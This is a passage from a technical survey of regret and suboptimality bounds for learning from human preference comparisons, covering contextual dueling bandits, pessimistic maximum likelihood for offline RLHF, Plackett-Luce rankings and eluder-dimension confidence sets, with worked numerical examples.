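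Saha's other algorithm, Sta'D, has regret of order $\sqrt{dT\log K}$, which is about 26,000 in this example. This rate is lower than $d\sqrt T$ when $\log K$ is smaller than $d$, which for 50 features means fewer than about $5\times10^{21}$ responses. With $10^{470}$ responses, the rate gives about 233,000.

These figures leave out large constants. With $\delta=0.05$, the full bound derived above is 3.6 million, which is more than the learner could lose. The bound falls below 1 per round only after about 23 million rounds. The theorem therefore describes how regret scales with $d$, $K$ and $T$, but is far too loose to predict the loss in an experiment of this size.

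### Other ways to choose the pair

MaxInP uses estimated rewards to discard responses but ignores them when choosing among the rest. Later algorithms use them in both steps.

The CoLSTIM algorithm, from *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022), chooses the two responses differently. It adds random noise to each response's estimated reward, with more noise where the estimate is less certain, and selects the response with the highest total as the first. For the Bradley-Terry model, the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, because adding independent Gumbel noise to two rewards and picking the larger reproduces Bradley-Terry choices exactly. The second response is the first one's strongest competitor, the one with the highest estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. The analysis also covers other link functions,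 including the Gaussian one, provided the link function's slope stays above zero and changes gradually.

CoLSTIM's theorem requires an initial period of random comparisons lasting at least $d^2\log T$ divided by the square of the smallest slope. Since the logistic slope never exceeds $1/4$, the example with 50 features would need about 553,000 random rounds out of a million, even with the most favourable constants. Bengs and colleagues used 500 random rounds in their simulations.

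Di and colleagues sort comparisons into layers by uncertainty, fit separate weights in each layer, and discard weak responses from one layer to the next. When the learner has measured every remaining pair well, it shows the pair with the largest sum of estimated rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty. Their bound replaces the number of rounds with the total variance of the labels. If $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the label in round $t$, then regret is of order

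$$d\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{t}\sigma_t^2}+d,$$

up to logarithms and constants that depend on the link. The variance is $1/4$ for a coin flip and close to zero when one response nearly always wins. If the better response always won, regret would be of order $d$ and would hardly grow with time.

But that case can't occur under the Bradley-Terry model with bounded rewards. A label's variance equals the slope of the logistic curve at the reward difference, so it is at least $\gamma$, and the bound still grows like $\sqrt T$. With reward differences of up to 5, low variance can improve the leading term by a factor of at most about six. An improvement that large would require a large reward difference in every comparison, whereas a learner that is doing well mostly compares responses of similar quality.

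Li and colleagues use Thompson sampling instead of bonuses. The learner draws a weight vector at random, favouring those that fit the past labels, and shows the response that would be best if those weights were correct. It then does the same with a second, independent draw. Where the data leave the weights uncertain, the two draws tend to differ, and the learner explores.

*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed that ordinary Thompson sampling can explore too little with numerical rewards, and added a term that makes optimistic weight vectors more likely. Li and colleagues adapt this term to duels by measuring optimism relative to the other response shown, since comparisons can't reveal a reward level. Their bound on expected regret is again of order $d\sqrt T$. For features of length at most 1, the bound grows with the size of the rewards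 like $e^B$, whereas $1/\gamma$ grows like $e^{2B}$.

Thompson sampling also needs less searching. With a million responses, MaxInP may have to examine $5\times10^{11}$ pairs in a round, while Thompson sampling needs only two searches, each for a single best response. The theorem assumes exact draws from the chosen distribution, but the simulations use an approximate method.

| Algorithm | Regret, ignoring logarithms in $T$ | Conditions beyond a linear reward and a known link |
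|---|---|---|
| MaxInP (Saha) | $d\sqrt T$ | Random comparisons at the start |
| Sta'D (Saha) | $\sqrt{dT\log K}$ | Finite $K$; random comparisons at the start |
| CoLSTIM (Bengs and colleagues) | $d\sqrt T$ | Finite $K$; options that span all $d$ directions; random comparisons at the start |
| Layered CoLSTIM (Bengs and colleagues) | $\sqrt{dT\log K}$ | Same as CoLSTIM |
| VACDB (Di and colleagues) | $d\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2}+d$ | Finite $K$ |
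| FGTS.CDB (Li and colleagues) | $d\sqrt T$, on average | Smooth prior over weights; exact sampling |

In simulations, the algorithms differ more than their bounds suggest. With 50 options and 10 features, Bengs and colleagues found that MaxInP did only slightly better than picking pairs at random, and took about 160 seconds to choose its pairs, compared with about 7 for CoLSTIM. But they had to guess the width of MaxInP's confidence set, because Saha had not reported it. When Di and colleagues tuned the width for every algorithm, in a test with 32 options and 5 features, CoLSTIM had only a slight edge over MaxInP, and their own algorithm had the lowest regret. Much of the earlier gap may therefore have come from tuning. In Li and colleagues' tests, Thompson sampling with the extra term had lower regret than the earlier algorithms. It also performed well without the term, although their theorem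 doesn't cover that version. All these simulations generated labels from a linear reward, so they don't test the assumption that the reward is linear.

### Can any algorithm do better?

Saha proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt{dT}$, by showing that such an algorithm would also beat a known limit for ordinary linear bandits. This lower bound matches Sta'D's upper bound up to logarithmic factors when the number of responses is small, but leaves a gap of a factor of $\sqrt d$ when the number is very large.

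Li and colleagues proved that when the available feature vectors fill the whole unit ball, every algorithm has regret of order at least $d\sqrt T$ for some choice of weights. The result applies once $T$ exceeds $72d^2/B^2$, which is 180,000 rounds for 50 features and $B=1$. So beyond that point, no algorithm can improve on MaxInP's worst-case rate by more than logarithmic factors when the reward scale is held fixed.

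Bengs and colleagues state a rate of $\sqrt{dT}$ for CoLSTIM, which does not contradict this limit because a constant in their result also depends on $d$. They assume that the comparisons cover every direction well, with the smallest eigenvalue of $\sum_{s<t}z_sz_s^\top$ growing in proportion to $t$. For features of length at most 1, the $d$ eigenvalues add up to at most $4t$, so the smallest is at most $4t/d$. The constant in their condition must then be at least of order $\sqrt d$, and putting this into the bound gives $d\sqrt T$ again.

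Bengs and colleagues also study weak regret, which counts only the better of the two responses, since a user who sees one excellent answer and one experimental answer can keep the excellent one. They prove that using this measure does not help in the worst case, where every algorithm has weak regret of order at least $\sqrt{dT}$ when feature vectors have length at most 1, and $d\sqrt T$ when each entry can be as large as 1. According to Li and colleagues' account of Saha's lower bound, showing more than two responses at once and recording only the winner doesn't improve the worst-case rate either.

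Regret can also stay close to order $\sqrt T$ when resources are limited. Liu, in *On Preference-based Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks*, proves a regret bound of order $\sqrt T\log T$ for a learner whose choices use up a budget. The bound includes a multiplier that grows as the budget shrinks.

### Whole trajectories

Pacchiano and colleagues carry the argument over to reinforcement learning by treating each policy as an arm. A policy's feature vector is the average of $\phi(\tau)$ over the trajectories it produces:

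$$\phi(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi}[\phi(\tau)].$$

If the learner knows how actions change the state, it can compute this average without running the policy. Then, as in MaxInP, it fits the weights to past labels, keeps the policies that could still be best, and runs the two whose average features differ in the most uncertain direction.

Because the score may depend on the whole trajectory, there are a great many policies to consider. With two states, two actions and ten steps, a policy specifies an action after each of 2,046 possible histories of states, so there are about $10^{616}$ policies. A bound that grew with the number of policies would be useless here, but that number doesn't appear in the linear bound.

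One step of the proof is new. The person compares two particular trajectories, while regret depends on the policies' averages, so the matrix of observed differences, $V_t$, isn't the one the regret argument needs. Let $\bar V_t$ be the corresponding matrix of average differences. Pacchiano and colleagues show that, with high probability,

$$\bar V_T\preceq2V_T+84\,L^2d\log\!\big((1+2T)/\delta\big)\,I,$$

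where $L$ is now the largest length of a trajectory's feature vector. Information about trajectories is therefore worth at least half as much information about policies, apart from a correction that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. After widening the confidence set to allow for this, the elliptical potential lemma applies to $\bar V_t$ and gives regret of order $d\sqrt T$. The numbers of states and actions don't enter the bound. The number of steps, $H$, enters only through $L$, which can grow in proportion to $H$ if the features add up over the steps.

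The result covers the number of comparisons, not the computing time. In each round the learner has to search over pairs of policies, and $10^{616}$ policies are too many to list.

If the learner doesn't know the transitions, it must estimate them from the states it visits. Pacchiano and colleagues add a bonus for actions that the learner has rarely tried in a given state. Regret is then of order

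$$\frac{d\sqrt T}{\gamma}+H^2\sqrt{dT\,|\mathcal A|\,|\mathcal S|}+H^{3/2}\,|\mathcal S|\sqrt{dT\,|\mathcal A|},$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 10 steps, 50 features and a million rounds, the first term is 50,000 (before dividing by $\gamma$), and the last is about 700 million. Linear rewards make the preferences cheap to learn, but they do nothing for the transitions.

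Text generation is the easier case. The state is the text so far, and choosing a word appends it, so there are no transitions to learn. If transitions had to be learned separately for each state, the number of possible texts would make the bound meaningless.

### Preferences without a reward

All of these bounds assume that each response has a reward and that labels depend on the difference between two rewards. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption but keeps a form of linearity. It gives each pair of items a known feature vector $\phi_{ij}$, with $\phi_{ji}=-\phi_{ij}$, and assumes that $i$ beats $j$ with probability $\mu(\langle w,\phi_{ij}\rangle)$ for a known link function $\mu$. Since $\phi_{ij}$ need not be a difference between two items' features, preferences can be cyclic.

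Without rewards, "best" needs another definition. Wu and colleagues use the Borda score, an item's probability of beating an opponent drawn at random from all $K$ items:

$$S(i)=\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K P(i\text{ beats }j).$$

Some item has the highest Borda score even when preferences are cyclic. Borda regret adds up how far the scores of the two items shown fall below that highest score. Wu and colleagues prove that every algorithm has Borda regret of order at least $d^{2/3}T^{2/3}$ on some problem of this kind.

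Their proof constructs a problem with $2^d$ good items and $2^d$ bad ones. Two good items tie, as do two bad ones. Good item $i$ beats any bad item with probability

$$\tfrac34+\langle w,c_i\rangle,$$

where $c_i$ is a list of $d$ plus and minus ones that differs from item to item, and every entry of $w$ is either $\Delta$ or $-\Delta$ for some small $\Delta$. The good items have Borda scores of $\tfrac58+\tfrac12\langle w,c_i\rangle$, and the bad ones all score $\tfrac38$. The best item is the one whose signs match those of $w$.

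When two good items are compared, each wins with probability $1/2$, so the result gives no information about $w$. To find the best good item, the learner has to show bad ones, and it loses at least $1/4$ each time. In MaxInP, the learner loses less by exploring as it discards poor responses, but here it can't discard the bad items because they are its only source of information.

The exponent $2/3$ comes from balancing the regret from exploring against the regret from settling on a suboptimal item. Suppose the learner explores for $N$ rounds and then settles on one item. Exploration adds regret of about $N$ and leaves an error of about $d/\sqrt N$ in the Borda scores, which adds at most about $Td/\sqrt N$ over the remaining rounds. The total is smallest when $N$ is about $(dT)^{2/3}$, and the regret is then also of that order. Wu and colleagues show that an algorithm of this type achieves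 the rate up to logarithms. It spreads its comparisons to minimize the largest uncertainty, fits $w$, and then compares the apparent winner with itself for the remaining rounds. When the number of items $K$ is small, the rate improves to $(d\log K)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, with the same power of $T$.

With 50 features and a million rounds, $d^{2/3}T^{2/3}$ is about 136,000, compared with 50,000 for $d\sqrt T$. The difference grows with the number of rounds. After a billion rounds, the average loss per round is 0.014 at the slower rate and 0.0016 at the faster one.

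No reward could produce the labels in this construction. The good items tie with each other, so they would need equal rewards and would then all beat the bad items equally often, which they do not. If each pair's features are the difference between the two items' features, a reward exists, and the item with the highest reward also has the highest Borda score. With the logistic link, a gap in Borda score is at most a quarter of the gap in reward, so Saha's algorithm keeps Borda regret to order $d\sqrt T$. The faster rate therefore depends on the labels coming from a single reward, as well as on linearity in known features.

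## What can be proved when the comparisons are already collected?

A learner given a fixed set of comparisons can't test a response that looks good but has rarely been compared. If it trusts its estimated rewards, it may choose such a response because of one lucky label, and more data about other responses won't correct the mistake. Zhu and colleagues prove that a cautious learner avoids this when rewards are linear. With $n$ comparisons, its suboptimality shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ if the data cover the best policy, even if they cover other policies badly.

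### Choosing by the worst case

The algorithm, pessimistic maximum likelihood, starts from the earlier confidence ellipsoid around $\hat w$, which contains the true weights with probability at least $1-\delta$ and has radius

$$R=C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}+\lambda B^2}.$$

The learner scores each policy by the lowest expected reward that any weight vector in the ellipsoid gives it, and returns the policy with the highest score.

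Let $\phi(\pi)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho}[\phi(x,\pi(x))]$ be the policy's average feature vector, and let $v$ be a fixed reference vector against which the learner measures every policy. The score is

$$\hat J(\pi)=\min_{\|w-\hat w\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\le R}\langle w,\phi(\pi)-v\rangle=\langle\hat w,\phi(\pi)-v\rangle-R\,\|\phi(\pi)-v\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

The second equality again follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. No weight vector in the ellipsoid lowers the estimate by more than the last term, and one on its surface lowers it by exactly that much. So instead of searching over infinitely many weight vectors, we can subtract a penalty equal to the radius times the uncertainty of the policy's features.

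The reader who made 90 comparisons of errors and 10 of length has true weights of $-1$ and $-0.2$. Suppose the learner estimates $-1$ and $-0.5$, an ordinary error with so few comparisons of length. Compared with a reference answer, answer A has one error fewer and answer B is 300 words shorter. Their estimated advantages are 1.0 and 1.5, so a greedy learner picks B. With a radius of 0.2, the penalties are 0.21 and 1.90, so the pessimistic learner picks A, which is better (the true advantages are 1.0 and 0.6). But the radius that the lemma supports after 100 comparisons is 1.8. At that radius, both answers score below zero, so the pessimistic learner keeps the reference answer.

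The proof of the guarantee splits the suboptimality into three parts. Writing $J(\pi)=\langle w^\star,\phi(\pi)-v\rangle$ for the true value,

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\pi^\star)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle part is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ has the highest score. The last part is at most zero because the true weights lie in the ellipsoid, so no policy's score exceeds its true value. That leaves the amount by which the learner underrates the best policy, which is at most twice that policy's penalty:

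$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)\le2R\,\|\phi(\pi^\star)-v\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

This is Theorem 3.2 of Zhu and colleagues, with the factor of 2 written out. The norm on the right is the coverage term. In the reader's data, this term is three times as large if the best policy differs from the reference by 100 words as it is if they differ by one error, so the same guarantee needs nine times as many comparisons.

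The bound doesn't depend on how well the data cover bad policies. The theorem also holds with any other policy in place of $\pi^\star$, so the learner does nearly as well as every policy that the data cover well. Because the norm applies to an average over prompts, a feature that is above the reference on half the prompts and equally far below it on the other half cancels out.

### One lucky label

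Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem with one prompt and four responses on which the greedy policy never converges. The true weights are $(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$. The third feature is zero for every response and is included only so that the weights can sum to zero, as their setting requires. Of the $n$ comparisons, $n-1$ are between $a_1$ and $a_2$, and one is between $a_2$ and $a_3$. None includes $a_4$, the best response.

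| Response | First two features | True reward | Estimated reward if $a_2$ beats $a_3$ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | $(1,1)$ | $-0.9$ | about $1.5$ | $c\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$ |
| $a_2$ | $(1,0)$ | $-1$ | about $1.4$ | $c$ |
| $a_3$ | $(0,0)$ | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| $a_4$ | $(0,1)$ | $0.1$ | about $0.1$ | $c/\sqrt{n-1}$ |

Here $c=R\sqrt n$, which doesn't depend on $n$ when $\lambda=0$, and the estimates are for large $n$.

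The actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ differ only in the second feature, so the $n-1$ comparisons between them give an accurate estimate of the second weight. The first weight depends on the single comparison of $a_2$ and $a_3$. With probability 0.27, $a_2$ beats $a_3$ although its reward is lower by 1. Maximum likelihood then makes the first weight as large as the limit on the weights' length allows, about 1.4 instead of $-1$. Because this weight is positive, the estimated reward is higher for $a_1$ than for $a_4$ and higher for $a_2$ than for $a_3$, so the greedy policy picks $a_1$ or $a_2$ and loses at least 1 in reward.

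The theorem states an expected suboptimality of at least 0.1 for every $n>1$. The loss is in fact at least 0.26, because the published proof also requires the comparisons of $a_1$ and $a_2$ to be fairly even, which the argument hardly needs. (If $a_1$ wins nearly all of a small number of comparisons, the length limit can force the first weight below zero, but the chance of this is never more than about 2%.)

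The estimate still converges in the sense of the earlier lemma. The error of about 2.4 in the first weight adds only $5.6/n$ to $\|\hat w-w^\star\|_\Sigma^2$, since one comparison in $n$ involves that weight. The norm measures how well the learner predicts comparisons like those in the data, but predicting them well is little help in evaluating the response that the greedy policy chooses.

Nobody has compared $a_4$, but the difference between its features and those of $a_3$ equals the difference between the features of $a_1$ and $a_2$. The coverage term for $a_4$ is $\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$, which is at most 1.42, so Theorem 3.2 gives a suboptimality of order $1/\sqrt n$. The pessimistic policy avoids $a_1$ and $a_2$ because their penalties never shrink.

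Zhu and colleagues simulated this problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each sample size 100 times. As the number of comparisons grew, the estimated weights converged in the $\Sigma$ norm and the pessimistic policy's loss fell towards zero, but the greedy policy still performed badly. The simulated penalty must have been smaller than the one the proof supports. With the explicit constants for 95% confidence and the best curvature constant that the limit on the weights allows, $c$ is about 26, so the penalty on $a_4$ stays above $a_4$'s reward of 0.1 until there are about 69,000 comparisons. With fewer comparisons, the pessimistic policy would choose $a_3$ and lose 0.1, which is still less than the greedy policy's average loss.

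The failure also depends on an unusual data set, in which $a_2$ meets $a_3$ only once however large $n$ becomes. With eleven such comparisons, $a_2$ would have about a 5% chance of winning the majority, compared with a 27% chance of winning the single comparison. If the number of these comparisons grew with $n$, the greedy policy would converge too. The failure also depends on the policy being allowed to put all its probability on one response. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that greedy use of the estimate is enough when the objective penalises moving away from a reference policy and the data cover that policy.

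### When caution costs more

If the first weight is $1$ instead of $-1$, the best responses are $a_1$ and $a_2$, with rewards of 1.1 and 1, and $a_2$ wins its single comparison with $a_3$ 73% of the time. The greedy policy usually picks $a_1$ or $a_2$, and its expected loss is about 0.27 for large $n$. The pessimistic policy still picks neither, so its loss is always at least 1. This is consistent with Theorem 3.2 because the coverage term for $a_1$ grows like $\sqrt n$ and cancels the improvement in $R$.

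In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared three rules for choosing from a finite set of arms with numerical rewards. The rules choose the arm with the highest average, the highest lower confidence bound or the highest upper confidence bound. In the worst case, all three come within a logarithmic factor of the best possible loss, which depends on the arm with the fewest observations. They also proved that no rule can be close to optimal on every problem.

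The case for pessimism is that it fails in fewer situations than optimism. Pessimism does well if the data contain plenty of observations of at least one good arm, whereas optimism requires plenty of observations of all the bad ones. If five of ten arms, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the rest have one observation each, the pessimistic rule has a better upper bound than the optimistic rule in at least 99.6% of cases. For language models, the condition that favours pessimism is plausible when the compared responses come from a model that is already fairly good.

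### Why the score needs a reference vector

Without a reference vector ($v=0$), the two responses with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$ from the earlier example each have an uncertainty of at least $1/\sqrt\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ doesn't help, because $R$ is at least $C\sqrt\lambda B$, so each penalty is at least $CB$ however many comparisons the learner has. Theorem 3.2 then guarantees nothing useful, although the learner may know with high confidence which response is better.

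If $v=(1,0)$, the unknown first weight drops out. The second response has no penalty, and the first has a penalty of $R/\sqrt{1+\lambda}$, which shrinks as data accumulate.

Subtracting $v$ leaves the greedy policy unchanged but can change the pessimistic one, although Zhu and colleagues remark that it doesn't change the resulting policy. With $\lambda=0.01$ and $v=0$, the penalties for the two responses are $10.05R$ and $10R$, which are nearly equal, so the learner chooses almost greedily. With $v=(1,0)$, they are about $R$ and zero, and the learner picks the first response only if its estimated advantage exceeds $R$. The reference vector thus determines how the learner behaves when it is unsure. Using the average features of a trusted policy on the same prompts as $v$ has the further advantage of cancelling any feature that depends only on the prompt.

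### A matching lower bound

No algorithm can improve much on this guarantee. Consider all problems whose coverage term, with $v=0$, is at most $\Lambda$. Theorem 3.10 states that for $d>6$, $\Lambda\ge2$ and $n$ at least of order $d\Lambda^2$, there is a feature map for which every algorithm has suboptimality of order at least

$$\Lambda\sqrt{\frac dn}$$

on some problem in the class. The upper bound has the same dependence on $\Lambda$, $d$ and $n$.

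The proof uses $d/3$ prompts with three responses each. The first response is a safe choice, the second is either slightly better or slightly worse than the first, independently for each prompt, and the third is poor. Only a fraction $2/\Lambda^2$ of the comparisons involve the second response, always with the third, so each prompt gets about $6n/(d\Lambda^2)$ such comparisons. Detecting a reward difference of size $\Delta$ takes about $1/\Delta^2$ comparisons, so the learner cannot reliably detect differences of order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ and guesses wrong on a constant fraction of prompts.

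All the weight vectors in this construction have length at most 1, so the lower bound doesn't show whether the upper bound must include the factor $1/\gamma$, which grows exponentially with the size of the rewards.

### Rankings of several responses

When a labeler ranks $K$ responses, theorists usually replace the Bradley-Terry model with the Plackett-Luce model. The labeler picks a favourite with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, sets it aside, and picks again from the rest. A ranking $a_1,\dots,a_K$, from best to worst, has probability

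$$\prod_{j=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(x,a_j)}}{\sum_{k=j}^{K}e^{r(x,a_k)}}.$$

With $K=2$ this is the Bradley-Terry model. The learner can maximise the full likelihood, or split each ranking into pairs and treat them as separate comparisons.

Splitting a ranking into pairs is legitimate because under the Plackett-Luce model, any two responses in a longer ranking are ordered with exactly their Bradley-Terry probability. The gradient from each pair therefore averages to zero at the true weights. For the case where each item has its own score, Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, interpret splitting as choosing the scores so that each item's expected rank, averaged over the rankings that include it, equals its observed average rank.

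The cost is that splitting ignores the dependence between pairs. If $a$ ranks above $b$ and $b$ above $c$, the result for $a$ and $c$ adds no information, but the split likelihood counts it anyway. With many rankings, the error of the full-likelihood estimate has covariance $\mathcal I^{-1}/n$, where $\mathcal I$ is the Fisher information of one ranking. For splitting, Zhu and colleagues obtain

$$\frac1n\,H^{-1}\,\mathbb E[GG^\top]\,H^{-1},$$

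where $G$ is the gradient summed over the pairs in one ranking and $H$ is the expected curvature. If the pairs were independent, $\mathbb E[GG^\top]$ would equal $H$ and the formula would simplify to $H^{-1}/n$.

Han and Xu's variance formulas give the precision lost by splitting rankings into pairs. When all rewards are equal, each ranking of $K$ items provides information $1-\frac1K\sum_{m=1}^K\frac1m$ about an item's score under the full likelihood, and $\frac34\cdot\frac{K-1}{K+1}$ under splitting. Splitting is therefore 94% as efficient for rankings of four items, 88% for rankings of nine, and never less than 75%. With nine items, it needs about 14% more rankings to reach the same accuracy.

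This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' simulation of rankings, in which they drew the features and weights from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution and used 10 to 500 rankings.

The finite-sample bounds of Zhu and colleagues instead favor splitting. Compared with the bound for splitting, the leading part of $R$ for the full likelihood has an extra factor of $K^2$, which is 16 for four responses and 81 for nine, and a smaller curvature constant. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a loose analysis of the full likelihood, and the variances support this explanation.

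Splitting rankings into pairs also takes less computation when the learner needs error estimates. Han and Xu calculate that for rankings of eight, the variance formula for the full likelihood takes 720 times as much computation as the one for pairs. But pairs from the same ranking are not independent. In the equal-reward case with nine responses, treating them as independent would make both the standard errors and any pessimistic penalty based on them too small by a factor of 1.8.

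### Trajectories

Theorem 3.2 also holds for comparisons of whole trajectories if a trajectory's features are the sum of its steps' features. The learner fits the weights to the summed features, then scores each policy by its average trajectory features, which again requires known transitions. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) reduces learning from pairs of trajectories to standard reinforcement learning, and extends this reduction to Plackett-Luce rankings of $K$ trajectories.

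The bound is much weaker for long trajectories, because small differences in reward at each step can add up. If the rewards of two trajectories differ by at most 1 at each step, $1/\gamma$ is about 5 for one step and about 22,000 for ten.

People can also compare single actions by how well things would turn out afterwards. Zhu and colleagues model these labels with the value of an action when all later actions are optimal, and assume that this value is linear in the features. Maximum likelihood works as before, but pessimism becomes difficult because the learner needs a lower bound on the value of each candidate policy, and these comparisons only give bounds on the value of the optimal policy. If the data cover every direction well, the greedy policy is good enough. Zhu and colleagues leave the problem open when the data lack such coverage.

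### Why the penalty needs linear rewards

The penalty has a closed form because a policy's value is linear in the weights and the confidence set is an ellipsoid. After inverting one $d\times d$ matrix, the learner can score any policy. With the 4,096 features of a model like LLaMA 7B, the matrix has about 17 million entries, which is manageable.

With a neural network, the value isn't linear in the weights, and the networks that fit the data nearly as well as the best one don't form an ellipsoid. For every candidate policy, the learner would have to search again for the network in this set that gives that policy the lowest value, with no guarantee of finding it. Using the network's gradients as features would restore an approximate ellipsoid, but for seven billion weights the matrix would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries.

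*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) bases its theory on pessimistic maximum likelihood but doesn't use it in its experiments, because the confidence set is hard to construct for a neural reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* keeps the confidence set in its theory by assuming a fixed encoder with a linear reward on top.

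Some reward models meet the linear condition. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a linear Plackett-Luce model whose features describe each response in terms of a rubric. The released data contain 793 usable rankings. For responses from two of the three language models tested, the linear model's rankings agreed with those of neural reward models about as closely as the neural models agreed with one another. A learner could compute the pessimistic penalty for this linear model directly.

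For neural networks, Zhu and colleagues suggest approximations from offline reinforcement learning, such as Conservative Q-Learning, or a penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model, as in InstructGPT. They regard their analysis as a rationale for that penalty, but it supports the penalty only indirectly. The theorem's penalty depends on which feature differences people have compared, and a response can be likely under the original model even if nobody has compared anything similar.

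Other methods avoid building the confidence set. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes value-incentivized preference optimization, which changes the training objective to discourage over-optimising the learned reward. Its error bound also shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ under sufficient coverage, but the proof again assumes linear rewards.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a penalty that doesn't require linearity. If the learner's uncertainty about a response's reward follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, the pessimistic reward is

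$$\mu-\frac{s^2}{2\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The learner still has to find $s^2$. For a linear reward it can compute the variance from $\Sigma$, but for a neural network it needs a separate estimate, and the formula is only as reliable as that estimate.

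## How do confidence sets and bonuses work without linearity?

For a linear reward, the learner keeps an ellipsoid of plausible weight vectors and computes its uncertainty about any pair with a formula. A general function class may have no weights and no ellipsoid, but the learner can still keep every function that fits the data and measure how much those functions disagree about a new pair. This is enough to prove regret of order $\sqrt T$ for many classes, but most of the resulting algorithms are too slow to run.

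### The functions that still fit

Let $\mathcal F$ be the class of candidate functions, and let $x_s$ be the input in round $s$, such as a pair of responses, with label $y_s$. Before round $t$, the learner finds the function $\hat f_t$ with the smallest total squared error on past labels. Its confidence set is

$$\mathcal F_t=\Big\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \sum_{s<t}\big(f(x_s)-\hat f_t(x_s)\big)^2\le\beta\Big\}.$$

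A function stays in the confidence set as long as its predictions on past inputs are close to those of the best fit. For linear functions, this set is an ellipsoid around the estimated weights. Russo and Van Roy developed the general version for bandits with numerical rewards in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*.

To choose $\beta$, consider a function $f$ that differs from the true function $f^\star$. Every input on which they differ tends to raise the squared error of $f$ above that of $f^\star$. Write $L_t(f)$ for the total squared error before round $t$. For binary labels, a lemma of Russo and Van Roy gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and in every round,

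$$L_t(f)\ \ge\ L_t(f^\star)+\frac12\sum_{s<t}\big(f(x_s)-f^\star(x_s)\big)^2-\log(1/\delta).$$

If the class has $N$ functions, replacing $\delta$ by $\delta/N$ makes the inequality hold for all of them at once. The best fit has no more error than the truth, so

$$\sum_{s<t}\big(\hat f_t(x_s)-f^\star(x_s)\big)^2\le2\log(N/\delta),$$

and setting $\beta=2\log(N/\delta)$ keeps the truth in the set. With a million candidates and $\delta=0.05$, $\beta$ is about 34. After 1,000 comparisons, the predicted probabilities then differ from the true ones by at most 0.18 in root mean square, and after 100,000 comparisons by at most 0.018. A trillion candidates would raise $\beta$ only to 61.

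If the class is infinite, $N$ is infinite too, so the proof uses a covering number instead, which is the length of the shortest list of functions such that every member of the class is within $\alpha$ of some function on the list at every input. The argument then applies to the list, with a correction for the approximation error. This correction stays small if $\alpha$ is about $1/T$. For a class with $d$ bounded parameters whose functions change smoothly with the parameters, the logarithm of the covering number is about $d\log(1/\alpha)$, or about 690 with 50 parameters and $\alpha=10^{-6}$. So $\beta$ grows in proportion to $d$, as the squared radius of the ellipsoid did.

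The exploration bonus is the largest disagreement within the set:

$$b_t(x)=\max_{f,f'\in\mathcal F_t}|f(x)-f'(x)|.$$

If the confidence set contains the true function, every function in the set is within $b_t(x)$ of it at $x$. For a linear class, the bonus is $2\sqrt\beta$ times the familiar norm of the feature vector. For other classes, the learner has to compute the bonus by searching for two functions that fit the past data and whose values at $x$ differ as much as possible.

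### The eluder dimension

In the linear proof, the regret in each round was at most a multiple of the uncertainty, and the elliptical potential lemma bounded the total uncertainty. A proof for a general class needs a replacement for that lemma.

Russo and Van Roy introduce the eluder dimension with the example of a politician who wants to hide her position from reporters, but whose every statement must tell them something they couldn't infer from her earlier ones. The eluder dimension corresponds to the number of statements she can make before the reporters know her position.

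Formally, an input $x$ is $\epsilon$-dependent on $x_1,\dots,x_n$ if any two functions in the class with

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-f'(x_i)\big)^2}\le\epsilon$$

also differ by at most $\epsilon$ at $x$. Otherwise $x$ is $\epsilon$-independent of them. The eluder dimension $\dim_E(\mathcal F,\epsilon)$ is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some $\epsilon'\ge\epsilon$, every input is $\epsilon'$-independent of the inputs before it.

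Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, and the learner knows that exactly one is good, with reward 1, while the others have reward 0. The class contains four functions, one for each response that could be the good one. For simplicity, suppose the learner sees rewards directly and without noise.

| Function | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
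| $f_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $f_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $f_4$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

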